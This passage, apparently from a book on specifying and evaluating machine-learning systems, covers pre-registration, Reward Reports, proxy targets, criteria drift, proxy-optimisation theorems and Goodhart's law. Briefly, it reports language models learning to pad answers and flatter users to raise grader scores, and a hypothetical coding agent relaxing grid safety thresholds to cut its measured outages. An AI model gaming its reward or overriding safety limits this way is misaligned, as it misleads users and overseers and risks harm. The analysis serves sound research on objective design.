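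The rule about using test data only once keeps teams from accidentally inflating their results. Suppose a team tries 20 models on the same 500 test cases, and each has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 83 per cent by luck alone. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the best score would still tend to overstate the model's true accuracy.

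Phase A comes before training but can come long after data collection. Researchers can pre-register a plan for analyzing a survey that somebody else conducted years ago. The protocol therefore does less than a full specification, because it protects the test of a model but does not ensure that anyone collected the right data. A team that writes its specification before collecting data could complete most of phase A while writing its dataset requirements.

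### Six students and a survey about depression

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students at Northwestern University use the protocol. Each had a 90-minute session to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 American survey, with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible features. The students could study the data beforehand, but Hofman and colleagues had shuffled the outcome columns, which preserved the range of answers but removed any relation to the features.

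The six students had a lot of freedom to choose different problems. Two defined "depression" by the answers to a question about general happiness, and the other four chose other outcomes. Several struggled to commit to a plan in writing, and more than one needed a reminder to do so before training. One student had planned to fill in missing answers with the average and later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the original plan because of the protocol.

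Hofman and colleagues then asked what the students would do if the test result were worse than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which could have made their results look too good if they didn't report doing so. Five of the six saw benefits in pre-registration, and all six saw obstacles, including the time it takes and the difficulty of choosing the best measure in advance.

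The sessions show that people can complete the form with some help and that it makes them notice choices they might otherwise have made without thinking, but not that it leads to more accurate results. There was no comparison group, and the people who ran the sessions, who included designers of the protocol, stepped in when students forgot the rules. The three who would have returned to the test data had just spent over an hour on an exercise meant to discourage it, so the form probably won't work without training. A better study would randomly assign research teams to pre-register or not, and compare their reported scores with their models' performance on new data.

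### What pre-registration cannot prevent

Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that pre-registration has limits. A team can pre-register a poor proxy and test it flawlessly. The developer of the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have done this with total cost. Pre-registration also can't make unrepresentative data representative or stop the world from changing after the test.

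Pre-registration also depends on honesty. A researcher can look at the test data and deny it, or pre-register a study and never publish the disappointing result. Even an honest plan is useful only if reviewers compare it with the finished work. One student suggested automatic logs of how researchers prepare data and train models. Hofman and colleagues suggest a lighter measure, saving each form in the time-stamped version control system already used for the project's code.

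They expect pre-registration to help most when fresh data are hard to get, because a company that receives new data every day will probably soon find out that its test score was too good. The lender, which waits a year for each new set of labels, therefore has more to gain from pre-registration than a website does.

### Documents that stay open after release

A model can change the data that its developers later use to update it. If the lender's model rejects irregular earners, next year's records will contain even fewer of them, and the lender will have no evidence that the model was too strict. Police forces face a similar problem when they use software to send more patrols to areas with many recorded arrests, because the extra patrols record more arrests there.

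*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for tracking these effects. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Gilbert and colleagues argue that any model becomes somewhat like this once people act on its predictions and retrain it on the results. A Reward Report records what the system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and what they expect to happen. The designers update the report as they change the system or learn about its effects.

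Many developers already publish model cards, which are short descriptions of trained models. Gilbert and colleagues don't think issuing a new card for each version would be enough. A model card doesn't explain why the designers chose a particular learning method or what evidence would change their minds. A company can also replace a model while the product around it looks the same to users. And the effects of several updates can add up in ways that a description of the latest version wouldn't show.

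The lender might write in its entry that the model should reduce defaults without reducing the share of irregular earners who get loans, and that the lender will reconsider if that share falls by a tenth. This is more useful than a general promise to monitor the system because staff will know what to look for and what would count as bad news.

Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to remove the distinction between specifying a system beforehand and evaluating it afterwards. This goes too far if it lets a team rewrite its expectations to match the results. The report should keep every old version, with dates and reasons for the changes, so that a reader can compare what the team expected with what happened. Pre-registration and Reward Reports are then compatible, since each new version can include a plan for the next test.

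Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the idea with reports on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project. These examples show that people can write such reports for quite different systems, but not that the reports prevent harm. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on policy, lists regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission among the intended readers. The long-term aim is for Reward Reports to become part of the process of certifying systems for use in particular fields.

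### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes parts of a specification compulsory for high-risk uses of AI, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The hiring company's model and the lender's would normally both count as high-risk.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into use, against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. The law lets providers choose the measures and thresholds and doesn't specify how far in advance, so a company could apparently train a model first and set the threshold shortly before the formal test. Kozyrkov's team, which lowers its minimum after seeing what it can achieve, might therefore comply with the wording.

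Article 10 requires providers to consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. Providers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases and gaps, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Stating these assumptions is close to naming a construct and its proxy. Under such a rule, the developer of the health software would have had to write that spending represents medical need. The assumption would still have been wrong, but a doctor or regulator could have read it and objected.

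Most academic modelling falls outside these rules. Article 2 of the Act, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A researcher who predicts reposts for a journal article therefore has no legal duty to define measures first, so voluntary pre-registration adds more in such work.

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union has since amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change postpones these duties and has been in force since 27 July. The lender should still plan its data without waiting. If it wants to know how rejected applicants would have repaid, it has to make the random loans at least a year before it can test a model on them.

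## What happens when teams optimise first

A lender that plans its random loans a year ahead would be unusual. Researchers who have watched data scientists work or asked them about it mostly describe people who start with the records their employer already has, try to predict something from them, and change the question when that fails.

### A car-finance firm looks for better leads

Passi and Barocas followed one such project at an American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and took more than 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had low credit scores or little credit history. It sold these details, called leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

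Some employees judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which they took to mean that the person could get finance. Dealers had different rules for approving people, so the first version of the task was to match each lead with a dealer likely to approve them.

Matching required records of dealers' decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting those records. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

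The team settled on credit scores. CarCorp had scores for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads, and these improved its predictions of who could get finance. The team thought a model might be able to predict everyone else's scores. But the law stopped CarCorp from getting exact scores without people's consent, so it had only ranges from other firms, and these overlapped. For example, one firm might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Business analysts then proposed that the model sort people into just two groups, above 500 and below, because market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance.

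Too many of the labelled leads were in the 476 to 525 range, on both sides of the line, where the best models did only slightly better than chance. Free tax statistics for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

The data scientist blamed the data. The business analyst, whom Passi and Barocas call Ron, said that his colleagues may have expected magic and that the task was too hard. He argued that people with good credit are much alike, but people can have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling or divorce, that CarCorp could not record. This explains why it is hard to tell a score of 490 from one of 510, but nobody had wanted to do that when the project began. Passi and Barocas don't report anyone checking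 whether dealers who received more people with scores above 500 were more likely to stay with CarCorp.

Ron had also given a good reason to expect failure. He imagined two people with the same age, income and housing costs but very different credit scores, and supposed that a dealer could finance only one of them. A model given only those three facts must predict the same score for both. Credit scores were valuable to CarCorp because they contained information that its other records lacked, and a prediction based on those records couldn't supply it. Predicted scores might still have helped a little, since CarCorp had few dealer decisions to learn from.

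Each change of target was reasonable, yet a chain of reasonable proxies can end a long way from the goal. Lead quality became the ability to get finance, then a dealer's decision, then a score above 500, and finally a model's guess at that score. Suppose each of these has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it and, in a simple linear model, depends on the earlier ones only through that one. The correlation between the guess and lead quality is then

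$$0.8^4\approx0.41,$$

so the guess accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in quality.

The changes also affected who would have got a loan offer. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, while the 500 cut-off would have excluded everyone below it, including people some dealers might have financed. But matching would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, so Passi and Barocas don't say which version was fairer. They report that nobody on the project explicitly debated the question.

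This was a single project, although Passi and Barocas saw similar things in other projects at the company. A specification would have required CarCorp to ask at the start whether it had labels for what it wanted to predict. It could then have paid a few dealers for their decisions, or given up sooner.

### Fifteen data scientists making do

Guerdan and colleagues are less critical of this way of working. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about their past projects and a hypothetical one. They describe the work as bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand.

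The interviewees judged a possible target variable by five criteria: its validity, how well a model could predict it, what resources it required, whether it would work in other places, and how simple it was. When a target fell short, they had five ways of changing the task.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses the approach of an earlier project | An essay-marking team adopts the measure of success that other researchers use |
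| Composing | Combines several outcomes | "Work ethic" is the gap between a student's grades and the grades her test scores predict |
| Swapping | Replaces the outcome | Heart disease proves hard to predict in diabetics, so the model predicts kidney disease |
| Bridging | Predicts a cheap substitute and checks it against a better, scarcer measure | Work on an early online lesson stands in for reading tests that few schools share |
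| Refining | Adjusts the definition | A data scientist and a vet rewrite the rules for labelling a pet's disease 20 to 30 times |

The essay-marking team's borrowed measure rewards agreement with human markers, but the most accurate model by that measure almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students rewrote an essay 30 times or more trying to get a perfect score, and the team had to find another measure.

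The kidney model had a less visible flaw. It used blood and urine markers closely related to the definition of the disease, so part of its accuracy may have been circular. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter about a model for clinical use. The "work ethic" measure is doubtful too. Its inventor noticed that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores agreed with records of who stayed on to graduate. But a student with a night job might also get worse grades than her test scores predict, copy homework and leave before graduating, even if she works hard.

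### Firm about accuracy, flexible about validity

The interviewees often accepted a less valid target if it was simpler or cheaper, or if they thought the stakes were low. Several were much stricter about predictive performance. One wouldn't proceed with a project unless the model reached an AUC of 0.7.

AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, counts a tie as half:

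$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+=s^-).$$

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two students who drop out, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three who stay. Pairing each dropout with each student who stays gives six pairs. The model scores the dropout higher in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the recorded label, so it can't show whether the label is worth predicting. Someone applying the 0.7 rule to Coston's law school model would reject it as a predictor of grades and accept it as a predictor of race.

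Guerdan and colleagues think people are stricter about performance because it is easy to express as one number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. But if a team must reach 0.7 and is free to change the target, it will tend to shift to a target that its records make easy to predict. Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual lowering of requirements "standard erosion" and saw signs of it in several projects.

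One interviewee kept to the original goal. A model for finding undiagnosed coeliac disease predicted test results accurately, but the clinic wanted to use it on everyone, and doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill. The team couldn't find a way round this and stopped. The data scientist later came across case-control methods, which biostatisticians had developed for data of this kind. Someone with different training might therefore have helped the team, though a fixed target would not have.

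### How many projects fail?

A sample of fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't show how often optimising first ruins a project. RAND, an American think tank, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024). *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) lists the five causes RAND identified: failures of leadership, poor data, staff chasing new technology, too little investment in infrastructure, and attempts to do what AI could not yet do. Of the interviewees from industry, 84 per cent named leadership as the main cause.

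In many of these leadership failures, leaders did not specify the problem. RAND gives the example of executives who ask for a model to set a product's price but need to know which price would bring the largest profit margin. It recommends that, before starting a project, leaders commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year.

Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of the interviewees were engineers without management jobs, so they may have blamed managers too much. RAND also asked about failure, and leaders may explain what they want just as badly in projects that succeed.

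Many people know the RAND study for the claim that over 80 per cent of AI projects fail, but RAND took that figure from other people's estimates, and its 65 interviews couldn't have produced it. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed the figure to RAND's own research. By 2026 the website MyBusinessFuture was crediting RAND with a figure of 80.3 per cent, supposedly from an analysis of 65 company projects. It also gave the shares of projects that firms had abandoned or lost money on. The number 65 very probably comes from RAND's count of interviewees.

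Other famous failure rates are no more reliable. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that the claim that 85 per cent of projects "fail to deliver" misreads a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner. Gartner had predicted that 85 per cent would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias, but such projects could still be useful most of the time. In 2025 journalists reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The podcaster Robert Wiblin went back to the study and found that 20 per cent of the organisations surveyed had piloted a custom tool and 5 per cent had put one into use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded.

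*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries, who said that fewer than half of their projects reached production. They most often named difficulty in understanding the problem as the most serious cause of failure. The researchers surveyed whomever they could reach, mainly in Europe and South America. PC Gamer's *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30%* describes a 2026 Gartner survey of AI in companies' IT operations, in which one project in five failed outright and fewer than three in ten were worth the investment. The failure rate is therefore 20 per cent if only outright failures count, and over 70 per cent if every project that wasn't worth the investment does. Gartner (2026) says that such projects fail most often when managers expect more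 than the tools can reliably do. Only 38 per cent of managers blamed poor or scarce data.

Kalinowski and colleagues count a project as a failure if it never led to a released product or was cancelled for not giving the expected results. By that definition the coeliac project failed, although stopping it was the right decision. The health software that ranked patients by cost counts as a success, since hospitals bought it and used it for years. Failure rates based on this definition therefore leave out some of the worst results of optimising first.

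### The optimisation mindset

Three Stanford professors, the philosopher Rob Reich, the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, are more concerned about products that work as designed. In *System Error* (2021) they criticise the "optimization mindset" of engineers, who are trained to take a goal as given and look for the most efficient way to reach it, and then apply the same approach to the rest of life. The goal may be a bad one, or the engineer may replace it with something easier to measure. Even a good goal may conflict with others that the engineer has left out. One of their examples is Soylent, a drink whose inventor saw meals as an inefficient way to take in nutrients. Efficient nutrition is the wrong goal for anyone who enjoys cooking or eating with friends.

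The mindset may help explain why data scientists are strict about AUC but flexible about validity. It explains less of what happened at CarCorp, where the staff argued about what a good lead was and changed the target because dealers wouldn't share records of their decisions, which training in philosophy wouldn't have provided.

In *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (2020), Dietmar Jannach and Christine Bauer make a similar criticism of their own field, recommender systems. They say that researchers rely almost entirely on measures such as prediction accuracy because these are easier to compute than other kinds of evaluation are to carry out. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary known for judging progress in the Vietnam War by counting enemy dead. In a typical experiment, researchers hide some of the items a person has already chosen and test whether an algorithm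 can guess them. If someone buys milk every week, an algorithm that recommends milk will score well, but the recommendation won't help the customer, who would probably have bought it anyway. Jannach and Bauer doubt that small gains in such tests lead to better systems.

Researchers have practical reasons for working this way. Anyone can download a public dataset and compare a new algorithm with old ones, while few academics can test anything on a real shop's customers. These quick tests are useful for discarding bad ideas, but researchers go wrong when they treat the results as evidence that people are better off.

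### What planning would have missed

The best argument for starting with data comes from the reading example in Guerdan's interviews. A data scientist at an online maths platform wanted to know whether rewriting the lessons had helped pupils who read poorly. Only a few schools shared reading scores, and more tests would have taken time away from lessons. A colleague's work suggested that pupils' performance on one early lesson was a good sign of how well they read. The data scientist trained a model to predict reading scores from that lesson, checked it against the scores the platform had, and used it to find that the new wording helped poor readers considerably.

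The data scientist said that the team would have collected everyone's test results if it had had unlimited access to data. If the team had planned in advance, it would probably have decided to do the same, which would have taken many hours of testing. Because it had too little data, the team found a method that required less testing and was good enough for the purpose.

Working with data also exposes problems that people wouldn't have anticipated. A manager is unlikely to guess that two suppliers divide credit scores at different points, and the vet couldn't state a full set of rules for a disease until there were mislabelled animals to look at. Zinkevich's advice to launch with a simple objective and revise it later relies on the same kind of learning. Guerdan and colleagues compare strict planning to urban renewal schemes that destroyed well-functioning neighbourhoods, but bad town planning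 is weak evidence about machine learning.

They also say that making data scientists pre-register a task would be like "blindfolding the bricoleur". This misrepresents the two-phase protocol, which lets researchers try models and then change the plan before they open the test data, as long as they report the change.

The maths platform and CarCorp both improvised substitutes, but the platform kept the same goal throughout and had some real reading scores to check its substitute against, while CarCorp's goal changed along with its substitutes and it had very little to check them against. A team with even a small sample of a trusted measure can improvise the rest without much risk.

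### Criteria that change while people grade

People who evaluate text written by large language models have a further reason not to fix everything in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who used such models at work. Each practitioner had a model pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, then marked some of the results as good or bad. Software called EvalGen used these marks to choose automatic checks for the rest.

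The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people began by rejecting any result that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept results in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Others, one of whom said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," couldn't decide whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike".

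Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people, especially as the researchers supplied the task and nobody needed the names for anything. A company counting mentions of its brand would know at once that "#Nike" should count. Some of the drift in criteria may have occurred because no decision depended on the results.

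The practitioners may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model, as Kozyrkov's team did with its minimum accuracy. We can't tell which from their grades. One person marked some results as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing that they were bad.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a chatbot's answers. The participants wrote their first criteria after reading only the request to the chatbot, and could add to or change them after reading three answers. Five language models did the same.

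The experts put much of their professional knowledge into their first set of criteria. One dietitian wrote that a recommended cereal should have less than 20 per cent of the daily allowance of added sugar. On average, dietitians began with 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. After reading the answers, they added or changed an average of 0.6 criteria about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

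Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes. When an answer suggested diets that one dietitian thought were potentially harmful, she added a rule against them. Other criteria copied what an answer already did. For example, after one answer said straight away that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should do this. The language models' later criteria mostly described what was in the answers, and one required an explanation involving the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted to keep out.

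Szymanski and colleagues ask whether drift is partly overfitting, with people adjusting their standards too closely to the few examples they have seen. They recommend collecting experts' criteria before anyone sees an answer, then having the experts review some answers if time allows. Their study can't fully separate the effect of seeing answers from the effect of a second attempt, because no group reread the request and tried again without seeing answers. Some of the dietitians' later ideas might have occurred to them anyway.

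Later software reflects both sides of the argument. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts that people discover criteria by reading outputs, but argues that this isn't enough for scoring, because the rules must also cover every case and separate one score from the next. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes instructors checking a language model's feedback to programming students. One participant, using a simpler tool, checked the feedback very inaccurately but still thought the approach would be powerful if it worked. *ValiAssist* recommends written criteria that instructors can inspect and revise, partly to guard against such misplaced trust.

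### Can written revisions satisfy both sides?

Letting teams change the target or the criteria if they record each change and give a reason would have achieved little by itself at CarCorp, because every substitution had a decent reason. The team would also have needed to compare each new proxy with the original goal, not just with the previous proxy. To do that, CarCorp would have had to get decisions from at least a few dealers, which its data scientists had asked for.

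Guerdan and colleagues propose that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start and leave the target open. This would help most with validity, where the standards were loosest. The data scientist working on pets' diseases was content if 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. If the team set that limit in advance and a vet checked a sample of the labels, the data scientist could still rewrite the definition 30 times, but the project could also fail. A minimum is much harder to state for "work ethic", which might be a reason to predict something else.

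When criteria drift during grading, a practitioner with 100 tweets could grade 50, changing the criteria as often as she liked, and regrade those 50 by the final version. She would then freeze the criteria and grade the other 50. If a new kind of mistake turned up in the second half, she would report the result under the frozen criteria and add a criterion for the next round. She could still learn from the outputs, but the final score would come from tweets that had no influence on the criteria.

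She should also write down what prompted each change. A criterion that corrects an error usually rests on knowledge she already had, but one that rewards something in the output needs a reason that would convince someone who had never seen that output. Relaxing "all" to "most", for example, might be justified if an editor was going to check the names anyway, but would not be if the names went straight into a database.

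The record needn't take much paperwork. Kalinowski and colleagues found that practitioners most often keep their requirements in notebooks, the files in which data scientists write and run code, so a team could record its reasons for a revision next to its experiments. People who distrust planning lose very little this way. There are still grounds for concern about revision, because a team that wants to launch can nearly always think of a reason to revise, so someone outside the team with the authority to refuse has to read the record.

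The arrangement also requires cases that nobody has looked at yet. Tweets are plentiful, and CarCorp received new leads every day. A clinic with 60 confirmed coeliac patients can't easily set half of them aside, and if it changed its target two or three times, it would have no unexamined patients left to test the final target on.

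## Why optimising an incomplete objective can make things worse

CarCorp halted its project before anyone used a model. When a team launches a system with an incomplete objective, the first results may be good, which makes the fault harder to notice.

A hypothetical news app shows each reader 100 items a day, $a$ of them light pieces and $b$ in-depth reports. Readers want some of each, and each extra item of one kind adds less value than the one before, so the true value of the feed is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. The app maximises clicks, and readers click only on light pieces, so its objective is $a$.

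| Light pieces | Reports | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The objective improves at every step, but true value rises only until the feed is half light pieces. A team that compared the first two rows would see clicks and value rise together and might conclude that clicks were a sound objective. Beyond 80 light pieces, readers are worse off than when the team started. The last steps reduce true value the most. Replacing the final report lowers it by 0.95, more than the 0.73 gained by going from 20 light pieces to 50.

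*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of language models. Early in training, answers tend to improve as their scores from the automatic grader rise. Later, superficial features dominate the score, and models learn habits such as padding their answers or flattering the user.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the news app's problem is quite general. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The person gives a machine an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine increases that objective as far as possible.

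Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one weren't, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

An omitted attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. The second theorem gives two conditions under which true value will fall below any given level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns, as in the news app, are a typical reason for the first condition to hold.

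Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no score can go below zero and that a chronological feed starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, true value can first rise to 20, with all four scores at 5. It then falls to 14.1, below its starting value, as revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two scores drop to zero. Optimising the sum of any other two attributes would lead to the same final total.

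The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always makes room for the others. This is true of a feed with 100 places, but less so if readers who find no serious reports stop using the app, because the app then loses their clicks too. An objective that counted clicks over a year might protect the reports without including them, though one that counted only today's clicks probably wouldn't.

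The model also assumes that the machine has as much time and control as it needs. Most real systems can't push every omitted attribute to its minimum, and the theorems put no limit on how long it takes for things to go wrong. They are a good reason to distrust a fixed objective under heavy optimisation, but a team can't use them to determine whether further optimisation is already making its own product worse.

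### When a proxy is harmless

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the second doesn't identify when proxies do harm. One problem is that true value might never fall below its starting level, because the omitted attributes can't fall far enough. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the objective counts only happiness. If both start at 3, for a total of 6, optimisation leads to about 4.25 for happiness and zero for beauty, which is worse. If both start at 2, the same final state is a slight improvement.

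The other problem is that the second theorem excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. A proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every state with the highest achievable value has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy can't lead to the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Applying this second condition only requires judging which states are better than today's, without putting numbers on them.

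The news app meets both conditions when it starts with 20 light pieces and 80 reports. If it instead starts with 20 of each and 60 empty places, the feed is worth only 8.9, so even a feed of 100 light pieces would be better. Optimising a proxy can therefore be no worse than doing nothing when the starting point is bad enough. It can also be harmless when the things the proxy omits matter so little that the best outcome would sacrifice them anyway.

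Neth also suggests comparing the value lost by using a proxy with the value given up to avoid using one. The best feed is worth 14.1 and the proxy's feed is worth 10, a loss of 4.1. Finding and maximising true value would be worthwhile if it meant giving up less than 4.1 on the same scale. The proxy's feed is also worth 3.4 less than the original feed.

### Limiting the system, or changing its objective

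Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within their model. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant. With a suitable objective, any gain in the score is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This would be safe for the news app but useless, since the app can't add a light piece without removing a report.

The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At each review, the person sets the objective to include the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the original feed, one more light piece adds about 0.11 to the value and one fewer report subtracts about 0.06, so maximising light pieces is right for the moment. At 50 of each, the gain and loss are equal, and the person should stop maximising light pieces. In Imbue's interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell describes this as using proxies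 for "local directions of improvement" rather than as definitions of what people want in the long run.

This remedy works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and acts slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies makes the process converge on the best achievable state, provided the objective always contains the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin and everything else stays constant.

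Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. To choose the next objective, they would have to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those they have never measured. They would also have to hold constant things they can't observe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both remedies would be hard to put into practice.

A guardrail is a rougher version of the first remedy. If the news app maximised light pieces but always kept at least 40 reports, the feed would be worth 14.07, very close to the best. Any minimum between 20 and 80 reports would beat the original feed, so the team doesn't have to choose the minimum precisely. But the team does have to know that reports matter and be able to count them.

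Neth suggests stopping optimisation when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether true value was rising or falling, but even that is hard to tell if the harm appears late or could have another cause. For example, readers who leave a news app in March may have grown tired of it in January, or they may have left for a competitor that launched in February.

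Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that limited optimisation can be safer. They study very capable systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid this change, but Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ruling out enough bad outcomes in advance would take an impractical amount of information.

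Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences aren't like that, and a second theorem only partly relaxes the assumption. Marklund and colleagues also prove that some limited amount of optimisation can improve on the starting point even with a very crude objective, but they don't show how to find that amount. In the news app, it means stopping somewhere between 20 and 80 light pieces, and there is no way to tell where from the click counts.

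### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. The examples from ranking are invented.

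| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for error | The film with the highest predicted rating is partly there because the prediction was too generous |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes | People usually watch good videos for longer, but the longest sessions come from people who have fallen asleep |
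| Causal | Acting on the measure doesn't affect the goal | Good articles attract comments, so a site prompts every reader to comment, and the articles are no better |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Sellers buy fake reviews because reviews decide who comes first |

The news app is closest to the extremal variant. Nobody cheats and the click counts are accurate, but the relationship between clicks and value reverses as light pieces take over the feed. A team that treats every failure as gaming may waste its effort. Keeping the ranking formula secret could make fake reviews harder to target, but it wouldn't stop videos from accumulating watch time while viewers are asleep.

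Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure. How much it matters depends on the kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, choosing items with higher scores keeps producing better items on average, though less good than their scores suggest. If most errors are small but a few are enormous, the very highest scores may belong mainly to items with enormous errors. In one such case, being more selective improves the chosen items at first, but extreme selectivity eventually gives results no better than choosing at random.

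El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough warning for errors of this kind, though it is far too strict as a general rule. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than about half the candidates may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also has extreme values, harm can begin only when selection is much stricter, and if those values are more extreme than the errors, the measure works very well among the highest-scoring candidates.

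Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one case, the largest errors occur on the worst items, so maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. They also describe a "benign" case in which the correlation between the measure and the goal disappears among the highest scores but the goal keeps rising. So a team that finds no correlation among its top 100 items can't conclude that its ranking is doing harm.

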